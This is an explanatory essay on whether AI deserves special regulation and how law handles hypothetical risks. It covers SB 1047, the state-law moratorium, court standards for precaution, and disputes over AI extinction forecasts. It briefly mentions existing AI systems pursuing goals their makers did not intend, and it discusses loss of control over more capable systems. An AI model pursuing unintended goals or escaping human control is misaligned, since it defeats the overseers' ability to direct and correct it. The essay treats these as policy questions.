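# AI exceptionalism and the regulation of hypothetical risks

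## What "AI exceptionalism" means

AI exceptionalism is the treatment of artificial intelligence as so different from other technologies that it needs its own rules. These may be stricter or laxer than the rules for comparable risks. Critics of AI regulation say that governments single AI out for strict rules over imaginary harms, while critics of the AI industry say that AI companies escape duties that makers of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors have long accepted.

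California had this argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill State Senator Scott Wiener wrote for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, and to some models derived from them. Developers would have had to assess whether such a model could cause "critical harms", including its use in making weapons of mass destruction or in cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage, and to build in a way to shut it down completely. These were hypothetical risks, meaning harms that had not yet occurred, so nobody could estimate their probability from past cases.

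*Empires of Exceptionalism* (Lee-Makiyama and Lozano Rodriguez, 2024), a brief for the think tank ECIPE, compared the bill's concerns to the plot of *Terminator* and argued that existing law already covered nearly every identified risk. It gave the examples of an insurer that discriminates by race and a terrorist who builds a nuclear bomb, both of whom break the law whether or not they use AI. The brief also reported Wiener's argument that legislators had a record with technology of "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought a law confined to the largest models would give the public false comfort.

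The two camps also favored different legal tools. SB 1047 was preventive (ex ante) regulation, meaning rules that apply before harm occurs, such as testing, licensing or disclosure duties. Its opponents put more trust in general law, which often applies after harm occurs, through criminal punishment or liability (a legal duty to pay for the harm).

### Stricter rules, or an exemption

SB 1047 leaned toward strict regulation. A year later, Congress came close to doing the opposite. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's tax and immigration bill, which included a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States and localities had about 1,000 AI bills enacted or pending at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be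 blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

It is unclear how far the moratorium would have freed AI from ordinary law, because the clause had an exception. According to Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's note for businesses, states could still have enforced a generally applicable law if they imposed it "in the same manner" on other systems with comparable functions. A ban on racial discrimination in lending would presumably have survived, since it applies equally to banks that use paper scorecards and banks that use neural networks. A statute written for AI would not have. Goodwin expected much litigation over which laws the exception covered. Late in the process, the House Rules Committee also exempted any law that carries a criminal penalty, as Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*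 reported.

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws written specifically for AI, though laws against fraud would still have applied when someone used a computer to commit it. States could have continued to pass laws about other particular technologies, such as elevators. The clause would not have replaced the state AI laws with federal safety rules.

The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding. Its supporters included Microsoft, Meta, and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium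 from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) called the measure "a gift to the tech industry at the expense of everyone else". The Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025.

Trump pursued the same aim by other means in Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so he turned to federal agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Secretary of Commerce was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allows, deny certain broadband funds to the states that have them. The Federal Communications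 Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. Trump also asked two advisers to draft legislation overriding state laws that conflict with his policy, with exceptions for child safety, most rules on data centers, and the states' own purchase and use of AI.

In the order, Trump argued that fifty different regimes burden companies, especially start-ups, that some state laws force "ideological bias" into models, and that the United States is in a race with adversaries. He did not argue that AI is safer than other technologies. The first reason applies equally to any product sold nationwide, so if AI deserves an exemption that other products lack, the main justification has to be the race. Lawmakers were still pursuing the idea in 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a draft bill that would override some state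 AI laws for three years, as The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reported.

### From the law of the horse to robotics

Lawyers had a similar dispute about the internet in the 1990s. Some argued that states were technically unable to control the internet, or that they should leave it alone even if they could control it. *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology* (2021) defines the internet exceptionalism of that decade by these two claims.

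In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), a talk at a Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace, the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook argued against treating that law as a separate subject. He compared it to studying the law of the horse. Many cases concern people who sell horses, race them, treat their illnesses or are kicked by them. But a student who reads every case about kicks will not learn much tort law (the law of civil wrongs), because the principles that decide those cases also apply where no horse is involved. Easterbrook said lawyers should get the general rules on property and copyright right, and then apply them to computer networks.

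Easterbrook also saw no point in fitting law to computer technology, because whatever he knew of it would be out of date within five years and he considered his own forecasts worthless. Courts had not even settled when a researcher may photocopy a journal article, although everyone understood photocopiers. He still supported some legal changes, such as clearer copyright rules where networks had made the old ones unclear, and property rights in domain names. But his general advice was to let people make their own arrangements when nobody knows what is best.

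One of the two arguments can hold where the other fails. The argument about general principles fails wherever a technology raises a question that those principles cannot answer. The argument about ignorance is strongest when a technology is changing fast, and it applies to limits on regulation as well as to regulation, since a ten-year ban on state AI laws depends as much on a guess about the technology's future as a licensing scheme would.

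Lawrence Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that the close study of one technology can teach something about law in general. He argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices, and "architecture", the physical or built world. On the internet, software is the architecture. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell him pornography, but a website of the 1990s could not, so a rule that worked in shops failed online. Lawmakers could change the rule, or they could push programmers to change the code, for instance by having browsers signal that the user is a minor. Lessig warned that a government can hide its policy in code, because people tend to take limits in software for facts of nature. He thought lawyers should worry about this kind of hidden policy offline as well. He was defending a special field of study and did not want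 to put the internet beyond the reach of the state.

Ryan Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, extended the debate to robots and AI and supplied the definition that later writers argue about. Under a weak form of exceptionalism, a technology is exceptional if lawmakers think it needs new laws. Robots already met that test, because dozens of American states had statutes on drones or driverless cars. The strong form is the old claim that the internet is a separate sovereign. Calo took a position in between, under which a technology is exceptional if its entry into everyday life "requires a systematic change to the law or legal institutions" to preserve society's existing balance of values or, where necessary, replace it.

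Calo's examples predate computing. Railroads arguably sped the adoption of negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, as the ordinary standard of liability. The effort to distribute the smallpox vaccine helped build the modern administrative state. Radio led Congress in the 1920s to create a separate agency, the forerunner of today's Federal Communications Commission. Calo expected robots to prompt similar changes, since they can do physical harm, act in ways their makers did not anticipate, and seem to people like social beings. For example, if a defendant owes damages only for harm he could have foreseen, a person injured by a useful machine may have no one to sue when its behavior surprises everybody.

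In Balkinization's *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin objected that a technology has no essential characteristics apart from the ways people use it. Meg Leta Jones built on that objection to test exceptionalism in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2017), the draft of an article she published in 2018. She took exceptionalism to combine two claims, that a dramatic technological change occurs and that it makes systematic legal change necessary. If so, the same technology should produce the same sequence wherever it arrives: new activities, strain on old law, then reform. She examined the printing press, cameras, computers, the internet and drones in different societies and found no such regularity. Legal responses varied with politics and culture. She concluded that no technology has ever been exceptional and that scholars should drop the theory.

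Jones's evidence is a strong argument against the idea that machines force a particular law on a society. It is a weaker argument against Calo's definition, which already refers to a balance of values. Two countries that value privacy differently can respond to the same camera by reforming different laws, and each may have good reasons for doing so. Jones does establish that somebody has to give those reasons, and that the newness of the technology is not enough.

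### Present systems and future ones

Maarten Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026) is the fullest recent criticism of AI exceptionalism. Herbosch first argues that legal writers often attribute to existing systems the properties of systems that do not exist yet. They do this when they discuss foreseeability, for example. Nobody can predict each output of a machine-learning system, but if the system works in a limited domain, people can predict the range of its outputs. A braking system may brake at a strange moment, but its maker should still have foreseen that it could cause a collision. On this view, the gap that Calo feared is narrower than it looks, at least for now.

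The argument is weakest for general-purpose models. Herbosch also classes these as limited, because they still fall short of human-like ability in every domain. But a model that writes software, answers medical questions and operates a computer isn't confined to a narrow domain. He grants that the technology is changing fast enough to make older assessments outdated. At that pace, a lawyer who waits until a property is plainly present may have very little time to write the rule.

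Herbosch's other complaints are about law. Calling a technology unprecedented can excuse people too easily, as if an opaque system made its owner less responsible for using it. It can also lead reformers to overlook what existing law does. Rules on liability and discrimination embody compromises that legislatures and courts worked out over many years, and a new AI statute may upset them by accident. Herbosch applies this criticism to both extremes, the European Union's AI Act and the American moratorium, and finds that each undermines some of its own aims. He still sees a use for a modest form of exceptionalism, which he says can expose real gaps and inconsistencies that lawmakers can then repair by adding targeted duties, such as documentation, to existing legal regimes.

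Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the word "AI" picks out no single class of technology, since people use it for statistical methods, chatbots, data centers and imaginary superintelligences. They conclude that policy aimed at "AI" as such will necessarily fail. That seems too strong, because a statute can define its own terms, as SB 1047 did with its thresholds. But they are right that a claim about one kind of system does not carry over to another, so anyone who calls AI exceptional should specify which systems and which risk they mean.

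### The consistency requirement

Both complaints at the start of this dispute rest on the principle that similar risks should receive similar treatment, and that a difference in treatment is justified only by a relevant difference in the technology.

The word "relevant" causes most of the difficulty. In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, an essay from about 2024, the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas considers the usual list of AI's distinguishing features: novel abilities, learning, reliance on historical data and rapid progress. Even if AI is unique in all these ways, he argues, it does not follow that governments should regulate it more heavily. Blockchain was also new, for example. His logic is sound, because a further premise has to show that the feature makes harm more likely, larger or harder to reverse, or that it stops existing rules from working. Novelty alone does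 not show this, but unpredictable behavior could, if it does leave victims without a remedy.

Arkoudas adds that ordinary software errors had done far more damage than AI by the time he wrote. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that AI had the worse record then, but it is little help in judging a hypothetical risk, which has no record to compare.

An exemption for AI also has to be justified by a property of the technology. Someone might argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power, electricity or the internet, and that because most of the economy uses it and other inventions build on it, a single set of rules for all its uses would cost more than rules for one kind of drug. That argument is at least based on a property of AI. Rivalry with China doesn't meet the standard, since makers of aircraft and medicines also have foreign competitors and still have to satisfy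 regulators.

The requirement can thus count for or against regulating AI. If an AI system and a paper questionnaire produce the same discrimination in hiring, consistency favors one rule for both, and a special AI statute needs further justification. If a frontier model carried the same chance of mass death as a badly designed reactor, consistency would favor duties of comparable weight, and a government that imposed none would be making an exception for AI. An inconsistency does not show which rule should change. Regulators may be too lenient on AI or too strict on the comparable technology, and Easterbrook admitted that nobody knew whether many features of existing copyright and patent law were any good.

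The legal scholar Tim Wu, whom Jones cites, remarks that whether something is exceptional depends on what you think it is an exception to. This explains much of the disagreement. A duty to test frontier models looks unusually strict compared with the treatment of ordinary software, which mostly reaches the market without anyone's permission. But a new medicine cannot reach the market until a regulator has seen the trials, so if medicine is the comparison, having no duty to test frontier models looks unusually lenient.

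## What makes a risk hypothetical, and what courts require before regulators act on it

A harm can lack a record of past cases because it is very rare, because nobody has been able to count it, because scientists disagree about whether it can happen, or because it depends on a technology that nobody has built. People who dismiss a risk as hypothetical usually mean that nobody has good reason to expect the harm, but a lack of past cases doesn't establish that.

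### Four kinds of hypothetical risk

No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in human history, but scientists understand how one could and can estimate the chance of it. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they extrapolate to large ones from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) otherwise criticize such estimates, but they describe this one as a rare exception.

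By the mid-1970s, studies had linked leukemia to high concentrations of benzene, an industrial chemical, in factory air. But nobody knew how many cases, if any, came from the much lower concentrations that American law still allowed.

In a third kind of case, the mechanism is in dispute. The Reserve Mining Company discharged asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. Under one medical theory, swallowing the fibers caused cancer, but the evidence was inconclusive. A federal appeals court still found in 1975 that the discharge endangered health, though it gave the company a reasonable time to stop. The D.C. Circuit relied heavily on that decision in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a ruling on leaded gasoline.

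Mirror bacteria are an example of a hypothetical risk. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Nobody had made such bacteria when 38 scientists warned about them in the journal *Science* in December 2024. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognize the bacteria.

Different evidence would settle each kind of risk. Telescopes can find asteroids, and better exposure records can show what low doses of benzene do, but the most direct test of a mirror bacterium requires making one. AI risks fall into all four kinds. A criminal's use of AI in a cyberattack has a familiar mechanism. The risk of human extinction through loss of control depends on systems more capable than any that exist and on a disputed account of how they would behave.

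### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the standard distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He thought people could arrive at a probability in three ways. They can calculate it from the structure of a situation, as with dice. They can count past cases, as when a champagne maker works out what share of his bottles will burst and treats the loss as a cost of business. Or they can use their judgment when a situation is so unusual that there are no similar cases to count. Knight called a chance measured in either of the first two ways "risk" and one estimated in the third way "uncertainty".

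If a harm of size H has a known probability p, a regulator can compare the expected loss, pH, with the cost of a rule. Under uncertainty, p has no agreed value. A regulator can still estimate it, but other people have no particular reason to accept the estimate. Most real problems lie somewhere between known probabilities and pure judgment, and courts have had to decide what regulators may do in those cases.

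### Antibiotics in animal feed

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to livestock to make them grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class of antibiotics that doctors use against human infections. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and that the resistance would pass to people, making the human medicines ineffective.

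Scientific support for a ban was mixed. Denmark had already banned the additive, but according to the laboratory report behind its ban, Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins, so there was no acute threat. The EU's expert committee on animal nutrition concluded in July 1998 that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could transfer, but the committee replied that it added nothing new. The Council banned the additive anyway, and Pfizer sued. The president of the Court of First Instance (1999) refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, because economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health.

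The full court upheld the ban in September 2002. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the judges did not require conclusive evidence of whether the risk was real or how serious it was, but said that officials could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Officials must first have independent experts assess how likely and how serious the harm is, as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. Political institutions then decide how much risk society should accept. They may reject their experts' opinion, but only for reasons that meet a comparable scientific standard.

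The court's main reason was that precaution would be pointless if officials had to wait for the harm to occur. It added that resistance is virtually irreversible and that doctors need a choice of antibiotics. Pfizer argued that resistant bacteria caused infections only in patients with defective immune systems, but the court answered that protecting those patients was a valid aim.

How strict this test is depends on which part of the judgment one reads. The Council should normally have obtained a proper committee opinion on the rat experiment, but the court excused the omission because the Council was already well informed. In a companion case about another of the antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, the Commission had not consulted the committee on that drug, but the court let it rely on opinions about the other antibiotics and on reports by national and international bodies. Segnana calls this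 lenient and approves of it. Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, sees a rigorous review, in which judges who were not scientists checked whether the Council's reasoning was valid without deciding whether its conclusions were true. Both descriptions seem right to me, because the court insisted on reasons but accepted fairly thin evidence for them.

### Leaded gasoline and benzene

American judges had faced the same problem in the 1970s. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Everyone agreed that lead is toxic in high concentrations and that cars emitted about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children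 from old paint, and nobody could tell which source the lead in a person's blood came from. Researchers also could not find an unexposed population for comparison, or ethically give volunteers harmful doses of lead to get results sooner.

The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments by five votes to four. A town in the path of a hurricane is in danger even if the storm misses it. The majority held that danger combines probability with severity, so a lower probability of harm can justify a rule when the harm is more severe. In Knight's terms, if a regulator acts once the probability p times the harm H reaches a threshold T, it needs a probability of T/H, so a harm ten times as large requires only a tenth of the probability. The court gave no such formula, and it added a limit on evidence that the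 formula lacks. Officials could draw on trends, incomplete data and theoretical projections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court was stricter with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, so it set the limit at the lowest level industry could achieve.

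The Court struck the rule down without a majority opinion. Four justices held that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" at the existing limit, and three of them added that it had to show such a risk was more likely than not. They did not require an exact probability. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor. OSHA could make cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

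OSHA might have won by relying on its opponents' evidence. An industry witness testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is not far from Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on. But OSHA rejected the estimate instead of arguing that the risk it showed was significant. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, would have upheld the rule because he thought the statute required no finding of significant risk, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*.

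### Hormones in beef

The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on a similar dispute in *EC-Hormones* (1998), after the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. WTO members may restrict food imports to protect health, but they must base the restriction on a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the risk did not have to reach any minimum size, and that a government could rely on the minority view of respected scientists. It also held that the doubt that always remains because science can never prove a substance completely harmless could not justify a restriction by itself.

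Europe lost the case. Its general studies linked hormones to cancer but did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One scientist advising the WTO estimated that such meat would cause breast cancer in about one woman in a million. The Appellate Body found that this single opinion, which did not rest on his own research into those residues, could not outweigh the specific studies that reached the opposite conclusion. It also held that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act before science has established a serious harm, did not remove the duty to assess the risk.

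### How far the tests agree

All four rulings let regulators act before anyone has been hurt and without a precise probability, but they require evidence about the particular hazard. They differ most on how large the risk must be. The benzene ruling requires a significant risk, the WTO sets no minimum, and the European court leaves the level to political institutions. Some of the difference comes from the laws the judges were applying. Another section of the Clean Air Act, for instance, required the EPA to find an actual adverse effect before it listed a pollutant.

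The cases all concerned substances already in use (lead, benzene, virginiamycin and the hormones), so scientists could study them directly. In the two American rulings, agencies were using powers that Congress had given them, but Congress does not have to find a significant risk before it passes a statute. These standards therefore seldom bind a legislature writing an AI law, and serve mostly as a guide to what counts as a good reason to regulate.

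Critics doubt that European institutions follow their own standard consistently. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined eight EU laws and seven regulatory decisions and judgments. Three of the laws, including two on genetically modified organisms, required relatively little evidence of a threat, while two required firm evidence. The decisions and judgments were more consistent, with six of the seven demanding a high standard of proof. Garnett and Parsons chose cases for what they could illustrate, so these counts do not show how common each approach is. They also cite earlier criticism that the courts apply the minimum standard of evidence unevenly.

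Their examples partly support that criticism. The EU's highest court upheld a European ban on British beef during the mad cow crisis, when there was no direct evidence that the disease had spread to people. Yet it rejected Danish and Dutch restrictions on foods with added nutrients for lack of evidence of a real threat. The severity of the possible harm may explain the difference, as it would under the leaded gasoline ruling. The court's interest in stopping member states from blocking each other's goods may also explain it.

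### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction from AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecast must therefore be able to explain it to those whose freedom this would limit, such as companies that would have to stop releasing open models.

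They consider three ways to justify a probability, which closely match Knight's. Counting past cases fails because nothing like extinction caused by AI has happened. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are little guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deduction fails because there is no theory of technological progress and governance comparable to the physics of asteroids. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero. Participants were paid to debate the question for months, but few changed their minds.

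They argue that a forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under a common scoring rule, the better forecaster's average advantage is on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. That is so small next to the ordinary variation in scores that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart.

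This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because it mixes rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose a tester looks only at events that a forecaster gave a 1 percent chance. If 300 such forecasts are sound and the events are independent, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one event occurs. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will, so a few hundred cases would reveal exaggeration on that scale. It is harder to tell whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI, and no scoring method can establish that in advance.

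In the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Tokson (2024) replied that governments have long acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. The courts plainly support him on this. But his opponents had said that the particular probabilities in dispute lacked any justification. They had not asked for exact figures, and they accepted that governments should adopt policies that would be useful whether the risk is high or low.

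Tokson also objects that the principle about reasonable disagreement would invalidate much existing law, and the cases again support him. Some scientists supported the lead manufacturers, and the EU's own expert committee opposed the antibiotics ban, but neither group's opposition was enough to block regulation. The courts did require regulators to explain their decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey of experts' probabilities does not provide an explanation. The WTO gave little weight to one scientist's numerical estimate for much the same reason.

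Tokson's best answer is that people can break the extinction scenario into steps and look for evidence on each. AI already beats people in some domains, which bears on whether it could surpass them generally. Existing systems sometimes pursue goals their makers did not intend. Humans and invasive species have wiped out less capable or less well adapted animals. He suggests estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the estimates.

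The evidence is relevant, but multiplying the probabilities adds little precision. If each of three steps could plausibly have a probability anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, the product lies between 0.1 and 73 percent. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used a similar calculation to reach a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that averages mislead when the inputs are this uncertain. The inference is also harder to support than it was for lead. The EPA knew that high doses were poisonous and inferred the effects of lower ones, whereas Tokson has to infer the behavior of much more capable systems from the faults of existing ones. A court might accept that as a theoretical projection from imperfect data, but the gasoline ruling did not involve a projection so far from experience.

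Because extinction would be so severe, the lack of a probability estimate matters more. Under the reasoning in the gasoline case, an enormous harm justifies action even at a very low probability, and if the harm is treated as infinite, any probability above zero is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment justifies believing in God. Tokson prefers "maximin", the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He would apply it only where the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial, so someone still has to judge the probability. The rule also gives no clear answer if regulation could itself lead to catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay pointed out that this is a confident forecast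 of the kind they consider unreliable.

In July 2025 AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and its AI experts had given it 8.6 percent. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, which complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claim that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, it was those of such forecasting specialists. The result is evidence about how fast AI improves, but it provides little evidence about whether people would keep control of a very capable system.

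The strength of the evidence also has to match the burden of the rule. The U.S. Supreme Court justices who demanded proof of a significant risk from benzene said that OSHA could still require air monitoring and medical tests below the exposure limit, partly to check its assumptions. By the same reasoning, evidence too weak to justify a ban on training more capable AI models could still justify requiring developers to test them and report the results.

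## Precaution and the value of waiting

A regulator with incomplete evidence can act on it or wait for more. The best-known guide to this choice is the precautionary principle, but people use that name for several different rules, and some are far stricter than others.

### Three versions of the principle

The weak version of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments endorsed it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15, if there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one bad argument for delay, but it leaves open how much evidence a government needs and what it should do. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the legal scholar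 Cass Sunstein calls the weak version a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

The strong version of the precautionary principle requires whoever promotes an activity to show that it is safe. Environmentalists adopted this version in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, which covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. How strict the requirement is depends on what the proponent has to prove. A drug company can meet a requirement to show that its product passed a particular trial, but not a requirement to show that the product will never hurt anyone.

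A third version applies only to catastrophes. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a formulation under which society should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if it could lead to catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. Applying this rule doesn't require estimating a probability, but it does require describing the mechanism. Without that requirement the rule would be useless, since almost anything, including a ban, could conceivably end in disaster.

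In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They need the right to life because the Rio Declaration's wording only removes an excuse for delay and creates no duty to act. They also rely on general agreement that the risk is above zero, which is a much weaker requirement than a plausible mechanism. A duty to regulate would not settle whether states should ban a system, test it or pay for research.

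### The paralysis objection

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he takes to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that such a rule gives no guidance because regulation creates risks too. If every option carries a possible risk, the rule forbids all of them, including doing nothing. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power for fear of accidents will probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A government that holds back a medicine for more tests protects some patients from side effects but denies others a treatment.

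Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains of the same size. Many also believe that nature is benign, so a new technology looks more dangerous to them than the hardships it would relieve.

The legal scholar Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version partly because it makes firms research the risks of what they sell. This is a good but limited reply to the objection that the principle forbids every option, because a duty to investigate doesn't do that, although it delays some options.

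Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, narrows the principle instead. He treats it as a case of maximin, the rule Tokson applied to AI, and uses John Rawls's conditions for when that rule is reasonable. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic. If every option could end in disaster, none guarantees an acceptable minimum, so the principle does not apply and cannot require contradictory actions.

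The condition about gains is hard to meet for a technology that is expected to bring large benefits. Someone who expects AI to help cure cancer cares a lot about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Another philosophical paper, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), rejects the search for a single principle. It argues that several practices from navigation together match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's rule does.

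In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel allows many versions of the principle but restricts how regulators may use them. Each version has three parts: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. A regulator might decide, for example, to restrict any activity that could cause mass death by a scientifically plausible mechanism. Steel requires consistency, so a version may not both recommend a precaution and recommend against it. Suppose the regulator wants to close nuclear plants, and coal would replace them. If climate change caused by coal meets the same harm and knowledge conditions, the regulator cannot use this version to justify the closure, and has to find another precaution, such as safer reactors, or adopt a different version. Steel also requires efficiency, which favors the cheaper of the remaining precautions.

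This answers the charge of contradiction, but it requires people who want to act on thin evidence to accept equally thin evidence against their own remedy. If a speculative account of how AI could cause extinction is enough to justify a ban, then an equally speculative account of how the ban could cause extinction is enough to block it.

### The European Commission's conditions

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) turned the idea into guidance for officials. They must first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can. If they then decide to act, six conditions apply:

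- Proportionality: the measure should fit the level of protection that society has chosen, and should not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but officials should consider milder ones.
- Non-discrimination: officials should treat comparable situations alike, and different situations differently, unless they have objective grounds for doing otherwise.
- Consistency: the measure should be similar in nature and scope to those already in force in equivalent areas where the science is complete.
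- Costs and benefits: officials should compare action with inaction, in the short and the long term. They should consider effectiveness and public acceptance as well as money.
- Review: officials should keep the measure while the data are inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society, and re-examine it as the science develops.
- Responsibility for evidence: the measure should be capable of assigning someone the job of producing the missing data. Makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives already have this job, but the Commission refused to make it a general rule for all products.

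Comparing costs and benefits answers much of Sunstein's objection, because officials also have to count the risks of acting. The Commission added that public health should weigh more than economic considerations. That settles some disputes, but not those in which either choice could harm people's health, such as whether to delay a medicine.

Precautionary measures are meant to be provisional, but the Commission set no end date for them and tied their duration to scientific progress. If nobody does the research, a provisional rule can last indefinitely. The last two conditions therefore depend on each other, and economists have explained why.

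### What waiting is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the classic analysis of the value of waiting in 1974, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The paper considers a natural area that people can either preserve or develop. If they preserve it, they can still develop it later, but they cannot undo development. If they expect to learn more about the benefits of each choice, preservation has extra value because it lets them use what they learn. Economists call this option value (Arrow and Fisher's term was quasi-option value). It exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

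In a hypothetical example, a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 2 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case deploying it at any time causes a harm of size H. Deploying it now is worth 20 − 0.02H on average.

Suppose people can learn for certain whether the technology is dangerous by waiting one period. They lose the first period's benefit, and in the second period they deploy the technology only if it is safe. The probability that it is safe is 0.98, so the expected value of waiting is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. Waiting is better than deploying immediately when 9.8 exceeds 20 − 0.02H, which happens when the harm H is greater than 510.

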